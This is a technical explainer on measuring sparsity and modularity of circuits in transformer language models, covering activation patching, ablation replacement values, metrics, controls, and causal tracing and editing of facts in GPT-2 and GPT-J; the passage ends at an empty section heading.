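# Measuring the sparsity and modularity of circuits in transformer language models

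## What it means for a circuit to be sparse or modular

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell how the model arrives at an answer just by reading them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out by studying the model's internals. Researchers often change something in the model while it runs and record how the output changes. In many of these experiments, a few parts of the model account for most of the effect, and researchers have often taken this as evidence that models contain small, separate circuits for separate tasks.

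### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". This prompt is slightly altered from one in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes such sentences. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

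If each word and the semicolon count as one token, the prompt's tokens are numbered 1 to 13. The second "John" is at position 9. The model makes its prediction at position 13, the final "to", so information about the names has to move there from earlier positions.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. A component is either an attention head or an MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 156 components.

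*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the running vector at each position through which components communicate. Every component reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Because components only add, an early layer's output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. A head in layer 2 can therefore affect a head in layer 9 without involving any component in between.

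Attention heads move information between positions. For position 13, a head computes a weight for every position from 1 to 13, with the weights summing to 1, and adds a weighted mix of what it reads there to the stream at position 13:

$$\text{head output at } i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from $i$ to $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies and in what form. A head with most of its attention weight on position 1 can copy "Mary" to the end of the prompt.

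An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix and puts each resulting number through a nonlinear function. These outputs are the activations of the block's neurons, and the block then maps them back into the stream. A block usually has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

After the last layer, a final matrix $W_U$ turns the stream at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a further function turns the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them, leaving aside a normalisation step, as

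$$\text{logits} = x W_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{output})\, W_U + \sum_{\text{MLP blocks}} (\text{output})\, W_U$$

where $x$ is the embedding of the last token and each output is the one at the last position. Every component thus has a direct contribution to the logit difference, the score for the right answer ("Mary") minus the score for a chosen wrong one ("John").

Ranking components by their direct contributions can miss those that act through other components. A head in layer 3 can add nothing towards either name and still determine where a head in layer 9 puts its attention. The sum attributes the whole effect to the layer 9 head, so finding the earlier head requires an intervention.

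### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is a subset of a model's units, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe the model as a graph whose nodes are steps in its computation, such as heads or neurons, and whose edges are the interactions between those steps. They define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for the behaviour.

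We use "unit" loosely to mean whatever a study counts and intervenes on. The choice of unit changes how small a circuit looks. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary and John task includes 26 of the model's 144 heads (18%) but, by their count, 1.1% of its pairs of a head and a token position.

The standard way to find out which units matter is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from a run on another prompt. It needs a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, a near copy in which the right answer differs. Changing one word of the example is enough: "Mary and John went to the store; Mary gave a drink to" calls for "John". There are three runs (the numbers here are invented):

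1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the clean prompt, save its activations, and record the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John". Say it is +4.
2. **Corrupted run.** Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the same quantity, still "Mary" minus "John". Say it is −4.
3. **Patched run.** Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen unit, for instance one head at position 13, overwrite the output with the one saved from the clean run. Let everything after that point recompute. Say the logit difference is now +2.

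The share of the gap that the patch has closed is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2-(-4)}{4-(-4)} = 0.75$$

The experimenter then repeats the patched run for each remaining head in the model. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run, as here, is called denoising, and it tests whether a unit is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run and tests whether the unit is needed for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two methods are not symmetric and can pick out different units.

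They also point out that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. Both versions of the Mary and John sentence are in English, mention two people, and call for a name at the end. A head that helps establish that a name should come next produces much the same output in both runs, so swapping the outputs has almost no effect. The head therefore scores near zero, even though the model may depend on it completely to finish the sentence.

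### Sparse, modular, inert, unused

Suppose a sweep over all 144 heads finds that eight of them account for nearly all of the effect. This result does not support the conclusion that the model has a small, separate mechanism for the task, or that the other 136 heads are idle.

It does support the claim that the behaviour is *sparse*, meaning that a small share of the units counted accounts for most of the measured effect. A finding of sparsity applies only to the behaviour, type of unit and intervention tested.

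Circuits are *modular* if researchers can disrupt each one separately and damage its own task much more than others. Testing this requires at least two tasks, so a sweep on Mary and John prompts alone cannot show whether circuits are modular, however lopsided its results.

A model can be sparse without being modular, or the reverse, as two hypothetical models show. Each has 100 heads and does two tasks, completing the Mary and John sentence and adding small numbers. The "shared heads" model is sparse but not modular, because both tasks use heads 1 to 3 and the other 97 contribute very little to either. The "two halves" model is modular but not sparse, because heads 1 to 50 handle names and heads 51 to 100 handle addition, with the work spread evenly within each half.

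| Invented model | Heads removed | Accuracy on names | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | none | 95% | 95% |
| Shared heads | 1 to 3 | 8% | 10% |
| Two halves | 1 to 50 | 8% | 94% |
| Two halves | 51 to 100 | 93% | 10% |

In the shared heads model, each task has a circuit of three heads, which is about as sparse as a circuit can get, but neither task can be disabled without damaging the other. The two halves model is modular, but neither of its circuits is sparse. A researcher who tested only the name task on the shared heads model would correctly report a three-head circuit for names but would miss that the other task uses the same heads.

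The other 97 heads have little or no effect. A unit is *inert* if it has no measurable effect under the intervention and prompts tried. It is *unused* only if it has no effect under any intervention in a stated range of inputs and combined removals, which is a far stronger claim. An inert unit may contribute equally on both prompts, like the head that helps establish that a name comes next. It may matter only for other text. Or another unit may duplicate its function: if two heads both copy "Mary" to position 13 and either one suffices, removing either changes nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found something close to this in GPT-2 small, where some heads take over the copying only once the heads that normally do it are removed.

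The definition of "unused" is limited to a stated range because nobody can test every combination of heads and text. A model with 144 heads has about 2 × 10^43 possible sets of heads to remove, and each set could be tested on many different texts.

### Where the claim of sparsity came from

In an early and influential paper, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2 and several other models. They gave the model prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". For this prompt, the ratio was 3.1% to 22.4%, or about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised it to about 13.1. They call the proportional change, here 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6, the total effect of the edit.

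To find where in the model this effect arises, Vig and colleagues used a method from medical statistics that separates direct from indirect effects. A drug may act on a disease directly, and also indirectly, by causing headaches that lead patients to take aspirin. In their analysis, neurons and attention heads correspond to the aspirin. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man", a procedure also called activation patching. To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" and held the neuron at the value it had with "nurse".

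They tested neurons on 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. Intervening on a tiny fraction of the neurons, mostly in the embedding and the first layer, had as large an effect as intervening on all of them. To test attention, they intervened on the heads' attention weights, using longer sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144, and the first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5. A randomly initialised model showed no such pattern, so the pattern comes from training. The abstract describes the effects as "sparse, concentrated in a small part of the network".

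Saying that 10 of the 144 heads produce the whole effect would overstate how concentrated it is. Vig and colleagues also report that many heads reduce the effect, so the total for all 144 is a net figure. A search that picks only heads that increase the effect will therefore reach that total with fewer heads than it would if every head increased it. The effect is still concentrated, since most heads contributed little on their own.

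Their results also depend on the question they tested. When they changed the profession to "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effect in GPT-2 medium spread much more evenly across the layers. They took this as a sign that the model had not learned a distinct, sparse representation of gender-neutral reference. The study covers only gender bias, so it doesn't show whether the same heads and neurons also serve unrelated tasks.

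Later work on circuits mostly assumed that they are sparse, and some of it made sparsity part of the definition. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's components. For each example, Li and Subramani keep the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of units. This is a reasonable way to get circuits of comparable size, but it sets the size of each example's circuit in advance, so the findings have to come from the tests that follow.

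The assumption is much less settled for a model's computation in general than this practice suggests. A research group in Barcelona published two studies in 2026 that reached nearly opposite conclusions. Both treat each head's transfer of information from one position to another as a separate edge, so a 100-token input to a model with 32 layers of 32 heads gives a graph of about five million edges. Both measure how much of the graph is needed to reproduce the full model's next-token probabilities on Wikipedia text. *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 models and found computation generally dense. Error fell roughly linearly as the subgraph grew, and in one 7-billion-parameter model, recovering at least the most likely token took about 30% of the edges. A few months later, *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) examined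 10 models with a different search and found that only about 0.1% of the edges were needed to recover the most likely token.

Much of the gap probably comes from the search. The earlier procedure kept every connected edge above a fixed size. The later one compared each edge with the others entering the same node and added the best available edge until it reached a set budget. Any such search gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient subgraph, so a poor search makes a model look denser than it is. Even with the better search, 1% of the edges recovered only 40% to 60% of the probability mass, and recovering more took roughly ten times as many edges. A model may need few edges to get its top prediction right but many to get the rest of its distribution right.

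Neither study contradicts Vig and colleagues. Reproducing a model's whole next-token distribution asks for far more than explaining why "Mary" beats "John".

### What depends on the answer

Explaining a behaviour by its circuit is useful only if the circuit is small. A person can follow and check an explanation that involves ten attention heads with known roles, but not one that involves half the model.

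Monitoring also requires the circuit to be separate. Suppose an engineer sets an alarm on the heads in a behaviour's circuit to warn when the model is about to produce that behaviour. If those heads are just as active during arithmetic, the alarm will go off then too.

A mistake about modularity does the most harm in editing, because editing changes the model. Someone who removes heads 1 to 3 from the shared heads model to stop it completing names also breaks its addition, and won't find out without testing addition. Li and Subramani found in six tasks that ablating (here, setting to zero) another task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks generally hurt performance about as much as ablating the task's own circuit. They therefore raise this worry about methods that rewrite particular weight matrices to change a stored fact. They think it applies less directly to safety methods that shift a model's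 activations along a chosen direction, since these leave the components in place.

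## Setting up a patching experiment

Two researchers can patch the same model on the same task and identify different heads as important. They may have corrupted the prompt differently, patched in opposite directions, replaced the original activations with different values, or measured the output on different scales. Each choice affects how to interpret the size of an effect.

### The pair of prompts

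Since patching traces only the difference between the two prompts, the choice of corrupted prompt limits what the experiment can find. Here are two ways to corrupt the Mary and John sentence:

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Clean | Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to |
| Swapped repeat | Mary and John went to the store; Mary gave a drink to |
| New names | Alice and Bob went to the store; John gave a drink to |

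The swapped repeat changes only which name occurs twice. It can reveal the units that detect the repetition and those that act on it. The new-names version removes "Mary" from the prompt, so a patch can restore "Mary" only if the patched activation encodes the name itself.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tried both kinds of corruption on GPT-2 small and compared the results with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. That circuit includes three "name mover" heads, which put most of their attention weight on the right name and copy it to the last position, and four earlier "S-inhibition" heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. With the swapped repeat and logit difference as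 the measure, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. With new names, they detected all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads.

A likely reason is that after a swapped repeat, restoring one name mover leaves the others copying "John", while restoring one S-inhibition head redirects several name movers at once. With new names, redirecting the name movers can't help much, because the prompt contains no "Mary" to copy. Running only one of these experiments would miss a large part of the circuit.

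Narrower changes to the prompt can isolate more specific information. Heimersheim and Nanda list several, including one that here would give "John and Mary went to the store; Mary gave a drink to". The correct answer changes to "John" but is still the first name in the sentence. A head that passes on only "the first of the two names" has the same output in both runs, so the experiment doesn't detect it, but it still detects a head that carries the name itself. They suggest using narrow changes like this one to explore, and a wide range of changes to confirm a finished hypothesis.

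The two prompts should also line up token by token, because the patch copies an activation from one position to the same position in the other run. GPT-2 splits names like "Bartholomew" into two or three tokens (Munigety, 2026, *From Correlation to Cause*), so replacing "Mary" with one of them would shift every later token.

### Noising or denoising

Denoising tests whether a unit is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the unit is necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show how the results can differ. An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the head does not restore it,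 because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron restores it completely, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the effects of the earlier steps.

If denoising a neuron restores 100% of a behaviour, the information needed for the answer passes through that neuron, but other units may have produced that information, and they may all score zero. Noising finds both the neuron and those other units in this case, although it can miss units that can substitute for each other, which denoising would find.

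For a sweep over single units, it makes sense to run both noising and denoising. To confirm a proposed circuit, researchers can noise everything outside it at once and check whether the behaviour survives. Zhang and Nanda's experiments all used denoising, so their comparisons may not carry over to noising.

### What to put in the unit's place

Removing a unit's information doesn't require a matched prompt. Ablation can replace the unit's value with one that isn't tied to any particular prompt, or with a mixture of the old and new values. However, the new value may cause damage beyond the loss of the unit's information.

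Zero has no special meaning inside the model. Suppose one number in a head's output lies between 8 and 12 on ordinary text, and later layers work properly only with values in that range. Setting the number to zero removes both the variation, which carried the information, and the constant of about 10 that later layers rely on. A drop in performance could come from either change.

**The dataset mean** would set the number to about 10 and avoid that problem, but a mean can also be a value that never occurs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean is at the centre. If a model represented the days of the week as seven points on a circle, mean ablation would insert a point that doesn't correspond to any day.

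Replacing a unit's activation with its activation on another prompt is often called **resampling**. The new value is one that the unit really takes, but it may still clash with the rest of the run. If a head's output comes from a sentence about Alice and Bob while every other head is processing Mary and John, later layers receive a combination that no single text would produce. The main argument for using a closely matched prompt is that it reduces this clash.

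**Added noise** usually goes into the input. The experimenter adds random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and then denoises one unit at a time. This needs no second prompt, but the model was never trained on such embeddings.

Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise disrupts the circuit as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping the repeated name kept this pattern but reversed the two names' roles. Adding noise to the repeated name split the attention, with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only 49% of the logit difference after noise, compared with 104% after a swap.

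The choice between noise and token swaps affected other tasks too. When GPT-2 small had to complete a date range with a later year, the two methods identified mostly different heads. For factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", noise gave a peak in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers two to five times as high as swaps did. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, however, swaps gave peaks that were up to four times sharper. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where suitable words exist, but they don't claim that results from noise are illusory.

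### The optimal constant

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing an activation can hurt a model's performance. The replacement can remove information the model needs, which the paper calls *deletion*, or insert information that is false or inconsistent with the rest of the run, which it calls *spoofing*.

In one example, a model must tell two inputs apart using a single component. If the component's information is removed, the model should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value for the other input, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The component matters equally in both cases, and only the replacement differs. The inserted value is also normal for that component, so staying within the normal range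 doesn't rule out spoofing, where the replacement carries false information about the input.

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's activation with whichever constant does the least damage. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss over the task's prompts when the component is fixed at $a$, with loss measured against the full model's own predictions. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a g(a)$$

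Li and Janson use gradient descent, usually starting from the mean, to find the constant $a^*$ that minimizes the average loss $g(a)$. Any other method that chooses its replacement $A$ without regard to the current prompt has an average loss of $\mathbb{E}[g(A)]$, which can't be lower than $g(a^*)$. Since $a^*$ also contains no information about the prompt, they attribute any loss above $g(a^*)$ to spoofing.

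They applied this to every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. For the median component, the middle column below gives the loss under the optimal constant divided by the loss under each other method. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Replacement | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
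|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Dataset mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random prompt from the task | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Matched prompt with new names | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

By this estimate, about 89% of the damage from zeroing the median component comes from using zero as the replacement value. The correlation of 0.590 is perhaps more worrying, since it means that zero ablation also ranks the components rather differently.

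The replacement value also changes how sparse a behaviour looks. Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 edges that reproduce the model's predictions on this task when all other edges are ablated. The loss with optimal constants was 32% lower than with matched prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with random prompts. A study that ablates with random prompts may therefore need a much larger circuit to reach the same loss on the same model.

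Li and Janson acknowledge that a constant chosen to keep the loss low may activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But GPT-2 small has heads that take over copying names when the usual heads are removed, so the concern seems fair for this task.

A constant fitted to one task's prompts also preserves whatever those prompts have in common. For example, if the head discussed earlier, which helps establish that a name should come next, has the same output on every prompt, the optimal constant reproduces that output exactly and the measured loss is zero. Using the mean over the same prompts would miss the head for the same reason. Zero ablation has other faults, but it would detect this head.

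There is probably no single right replacement value. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates every circuit together with a stated rule for what to replace and what to replace it with, and a reader should expect at least that much detail. Reporting results under two rules is even better. Li and Subramani, for example, repeated their zero-ablation experiments using mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

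### How to measure the change

Researchers usually report a denoising effect as the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes. If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and patching a head raises the corrupted value to 1.5, the patch has restored 4.5 of the 6 points, or 75%. For noising, the numerator is the clean value minus the patched value, so a noised run that ends at 1.5 has lost 1.5 of the 6 points, or 25%.

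These percentages need not add up to 100%. Munigety patched the heads of GPT-2 small at the last position, using prompt pairs that differed only in the names. Head 9 in layer 9 (written 9.9, counting from zero) alone restored 102% of the gap. Heads 9.6 and 10.0 restored 32% and 11%, while head 10.7 scored −54%. Other heads can therefore contribute even when one head restores the whole gap.

Logit difference suits transformers because the components' direct contributions to it add up. It also cancels out anything that raises "Mary" and "John" equally. Probability behaves differently. If these were the only two possible words, a logit difference of $d$ would give "Mary" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$:

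| Logit difference | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 4.7% | 18.2% | 50% | 81.8% | 95.3% |

A head that adds 1.5 to the logit difference raises the probability by about 14 points if the difference starts at −3, and by about 32 points if it starts at 0. The head's measured effect on the probability therefore depends on the rest of the model.

Measuring probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two such heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, which they called negative name movers because they lower the score of the name they attend to. Restoring either one in the corrupted run should make "Mary" less likely. But when Zhang and Nanda used the swapped repeat, "Mary" already had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and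 went undetected because their cut-off for a negative effect was about −0.027. When they replaced all three names in the prompt with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and the probability measure missed both heads, though logit difference still detected them.

Missing the harmful heads distorts the count, as it could in the gender bias study, because a circuit without them can appear to recover the whole behaviour even though it is incomplete.

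A third option, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the model's entire output with its output on the clean prompt:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P) = \sum_{t} P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

The sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. KL divergence penalises a circuit for being too confident as well as too unsure, so leaving out harmful heads no longer counts as success. However, it also counts changes unrelated to the choice between the two names. It can also miss negative heads in a sweep. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the first two names, KL divergence detected all three name movers but neither negative head.

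The choice of measure can also change where in the prompt an effect appears. Using factual prompts with token swaps, Zhang and Nanda compared MLP effects at the last token of the subject (such as a landmark's name) with those at its middle tokens. The total effect at the last token was 4.33 times the total at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

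Logit difference can also mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely damages the model can look helpful. In the example above, a patch that left the model with no preference between the names would move the logit difference from −3 to 0 and score 50%, without restoring anything. Checking the two logits separately reveals the problem, because the logit for "John" will have fallen while the logit for "Mary" has not risen. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, which takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most when the measures disagree.

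### Controls

Removing almost any large set of components will hurt a model somewhat. A drop in accuracy after ablating a circuit therefore needs a comparison, and the most useful is a random set of units from outside the circuit, matched to it in number and type. Li and Subramani build this into their score:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}$$

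Suppose the intact model scores 90%, removing the circuit lowers the score to 27%, and removing a matched random set lowers it to 72%. The circuit's necessity is then (72 − 27)/90 = 0.5. Without the control, the necessity would include the full 63-point drop, although removing a random set already lowers the score by 18 points.

Matching by type is important because removing an MLP block has a very different effect from removing an attention head. In GPT-2, the first MLP block alone has a large effect on almost any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, which Li and Subramani tested, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. A random set drawn without regard to type would be nearly all heads, and the circuit would seem special only because it contains MLP blocks.

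Larger circuits are harder to match with random controls. If a circuit includes 20 of a model's 26 MLP blocks, only six remain for the control. One random set may be unusually harmful or harmless, so it's better to draw many and report the spread. Even then, a circuit that has a larger effect than its controls could consist of components that every task needs.

Two further checks test the patching code itself and take very little compute. Overwriting a unit with its own value from the same run should change nothing. Overwriting the whole residual stream at one layer, at every position, with clean values should fully restore the clean output. If either check fails, the code has a bug.

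*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching unrelated activations as another control, and testing on families of prompts not used to find the circuit. Li and Subramani, for example, found their circuits with 1,000 prompts per task and measured the damage on 200 others. New wording is a harder test than new examples of the same template. Munigety reworded the Mary and John sentence as "After … arrived at the …, it was … who handed a … to", and head 9.9 still restored 96% of the gap, compared with 102% for the original wording.

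## Finding the layers and token positions where patching has an effect

A search for a circuit usually starts with a sweep over the residual stream. The experimenter picks one layer and one token position in the corrupted run, replaces the stream vector there with its value from the clean run, and records how much of the gap between the two runs' outputs the patch closes. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a grid of scores. A high score means that the information separating the two prompts is present at that layer and position. It doesn't show which component wrote that information, because the stream vector is the sum of everything written at that position so far.

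### Scores that the set-up fixes in advance

In the swapped-repeat version of the Mary and John task, the two prompts differ only in the name at position 9. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, so an experimenter can patch the stream at 13 points: before each layer and after the last one. With 13 token positions, that makes 169 cells. Most of their scores follow from the way transformers work:

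| Where the patch goes in | Positions 1–8 | Position 9 (changed name) | Positions 10–12 | Position 13 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Between layers | 0% | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| After layer 11 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Attention never reads from later positions, so positions 1 to 8 hold the same vectors in both runs. Before layer 0, the runs differ only in the embedding at position 9, and restoring it turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one. After layer 11, the model computes its prediction from position 13 alone. These facts determine 114 of the 169 scores. Even a model with random weights would produce the two scores of 100%, as long as the two prompts gave different outputs.

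The other 55 cells are the informative ones. Suppose position 9 scores near 100% up to the input of layer 7, and position 13 scores near 100% from the input of layer 9. Then at least one attention head in layers 7 and 8 must have carried the effect from position 9 to position 13, since MLP blocks work on one position at a time. The experimenter can look for it by patching each head in those two layers at position 13. MLP blocks may still matter, because they can change the information before or after a head moves it.

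The number of high-scoring cells is a poor measure of how much computation the model performs. Information that stays at position 9 for seven layers produces seven high scores, even if no component uses it in those layers.

Munigety ran this sweep on GPT-2 small with 30 pairs of slightly longer prompts, patching the input to each of the 12 layers at 15 positions. The prompts in each pair differed in all the names, so patching a single position at the input to layer 0 did not have to produce a 100% effect. Patching the position of the right name had a positive effect throughout the model. Patching the position of the repeated name had a large negative effect in the early layers, which shrank by the middle of the model. By layers 10 and 11, patching the last position had the largest effect. This fits the high scores of heads in layers 9 and 10 when Munigety patched heads one at a time.

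Munigety interprets the negative effect as a sign of the S-inhibition heads, but part of it may have a simpler cause. If the corrupted sentence is about other people, patching in "John" introduces that name, which probably raises its logit and so lowers the logit difference.

### Causal tracing of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known sweep of this kind in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, to find where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, corrupts the prompt with noise and then restores the original activation at one layer and token position at a time.

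They took 1,000 prompts that the model completes correctly and added noise to the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), at the usual three standard deviations and with ten noise samples per prompt. This cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, leaving roughly 18.6 points to recover. The largest average recoveries were:

| Restored activations | Position | Centred on layer | Points recovered |
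|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | – | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last token of prompt | 32 | 8.0 |

An appendix to their paper implies a lower figure for the first row, about 6.5 points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token after the last layer necessarily recovers everything. Meng and colleagues call the strong effects just before the prediction "unsurprising", and their new finding was the peak at the last subject token.

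The method doesn't guarantee that peak when the subject has several tokens. The noise affects all of them, so restoring the last one before layer 0 brings back only a fragment of the name, such as the "le" of "Needle". If restoring the same position at layer 15 recovers much more of the answer, earlier layers must have moved information about the rest of the name to that position. But if the subject is a single token, restoring it before layer 0 removes all the noise, so it would recover the whole answer in any model.

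The effect is spread over more layers than a single bright spot on the grid suggests. Restoring the output of one MLP block or one attention layer did almost nothing, so Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time. The 6.6 points therefore come from restoring ten MLP blocks at one position, and they make up about a third of the total. A ten-layer window also makes the important layers harder to locate, because every window that includes one can score well.

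The best location also varies between facts. When Meng and colleagues chose the best MLP window separately for each prompt, the probability recovered to an average of 23.6%, compared with 15.0% at the best fixed location. Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the 23.6% figure, but some of the variation looks real. The decisive token was "Windows" in a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, while "Electric" wasn't decisive in a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric.

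The size of the peak also depends on the method. Zhang and Nanda's comparisons showed that the peak stands out more when the input is corrupted with noise and when the effect is measured in probability. The noise level matters too. When Meng and colleagues used noise of one standard deviation instead of three, the model lost so little accuracy that there was hardly anything to restore.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the effect at the last subject token depends on MLP blocks. Meng and colleagues restored the clean stream vector at that token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Vectors restored in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those restored in higher layers kept most of it. This suggests that the MLP blocks in between turn a representation of the name into one that later layers can use to get the answer. Holding the attention outputs at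 their corrupted values did not produce the same difference between layers. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that middle MLP blocks recall properties of the subject and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token.

The pattern was similar in GPT-J and in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although attention in the first layers mattered more in both. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the tracing on GPT-J and also found strong early attention effects. A follow-up that froze attention at the last subject token suggested that this attention recognises the subject's name and does little to recall the fact. Later studies used other methods, including blocking attention between chosen positions. According to the summary of these studies in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), MLP layers first add attributes to the subject's representation,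 and information then moves from the subject to the last token. Information about the relation, such as "is located in", reaches the last token separately, from early layers.

### Is the located layer the best one to edit?

Meng and colleagues also built an editing method, ROME. It changes one matrix in a middle MLP block so that the model gives a new answer, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. They took ROME's success as support for their account of where facts are stored. If that reasoning is right, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing shows the largest effect for that fact.

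Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knows. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with ROME's success when editing the same layer. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 (counting from one), which is ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. Across the nine layers they tried, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

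One weakness of this comparison is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had very little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noised prompt, the task most similar to causal tracing.

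Restricting the analysis to facts with tracing effects concentrated in a few layers made almost no difference, and neither did switching to a second dataset or a different model, GPT-2 XL.

Causal tracing could still be right about where information is, despite these results. Hase and colleagues argue that tracing locates the representations that carry a fact, while the success of an edit depends on where a change can best alter the output. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, which is on average a better place to edit than other tokens. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store a given fact, in which case edits should work in many of them.

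A plausible explanation is that a strong enough addition to the residual stream from one layer can outweigh what other layers contributed. An engineer can then change a fact without changing the weights that originally supplied it, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was stored, particularly if nobody tried the same edit elsewhere.

### Deleting and swapping whole layers

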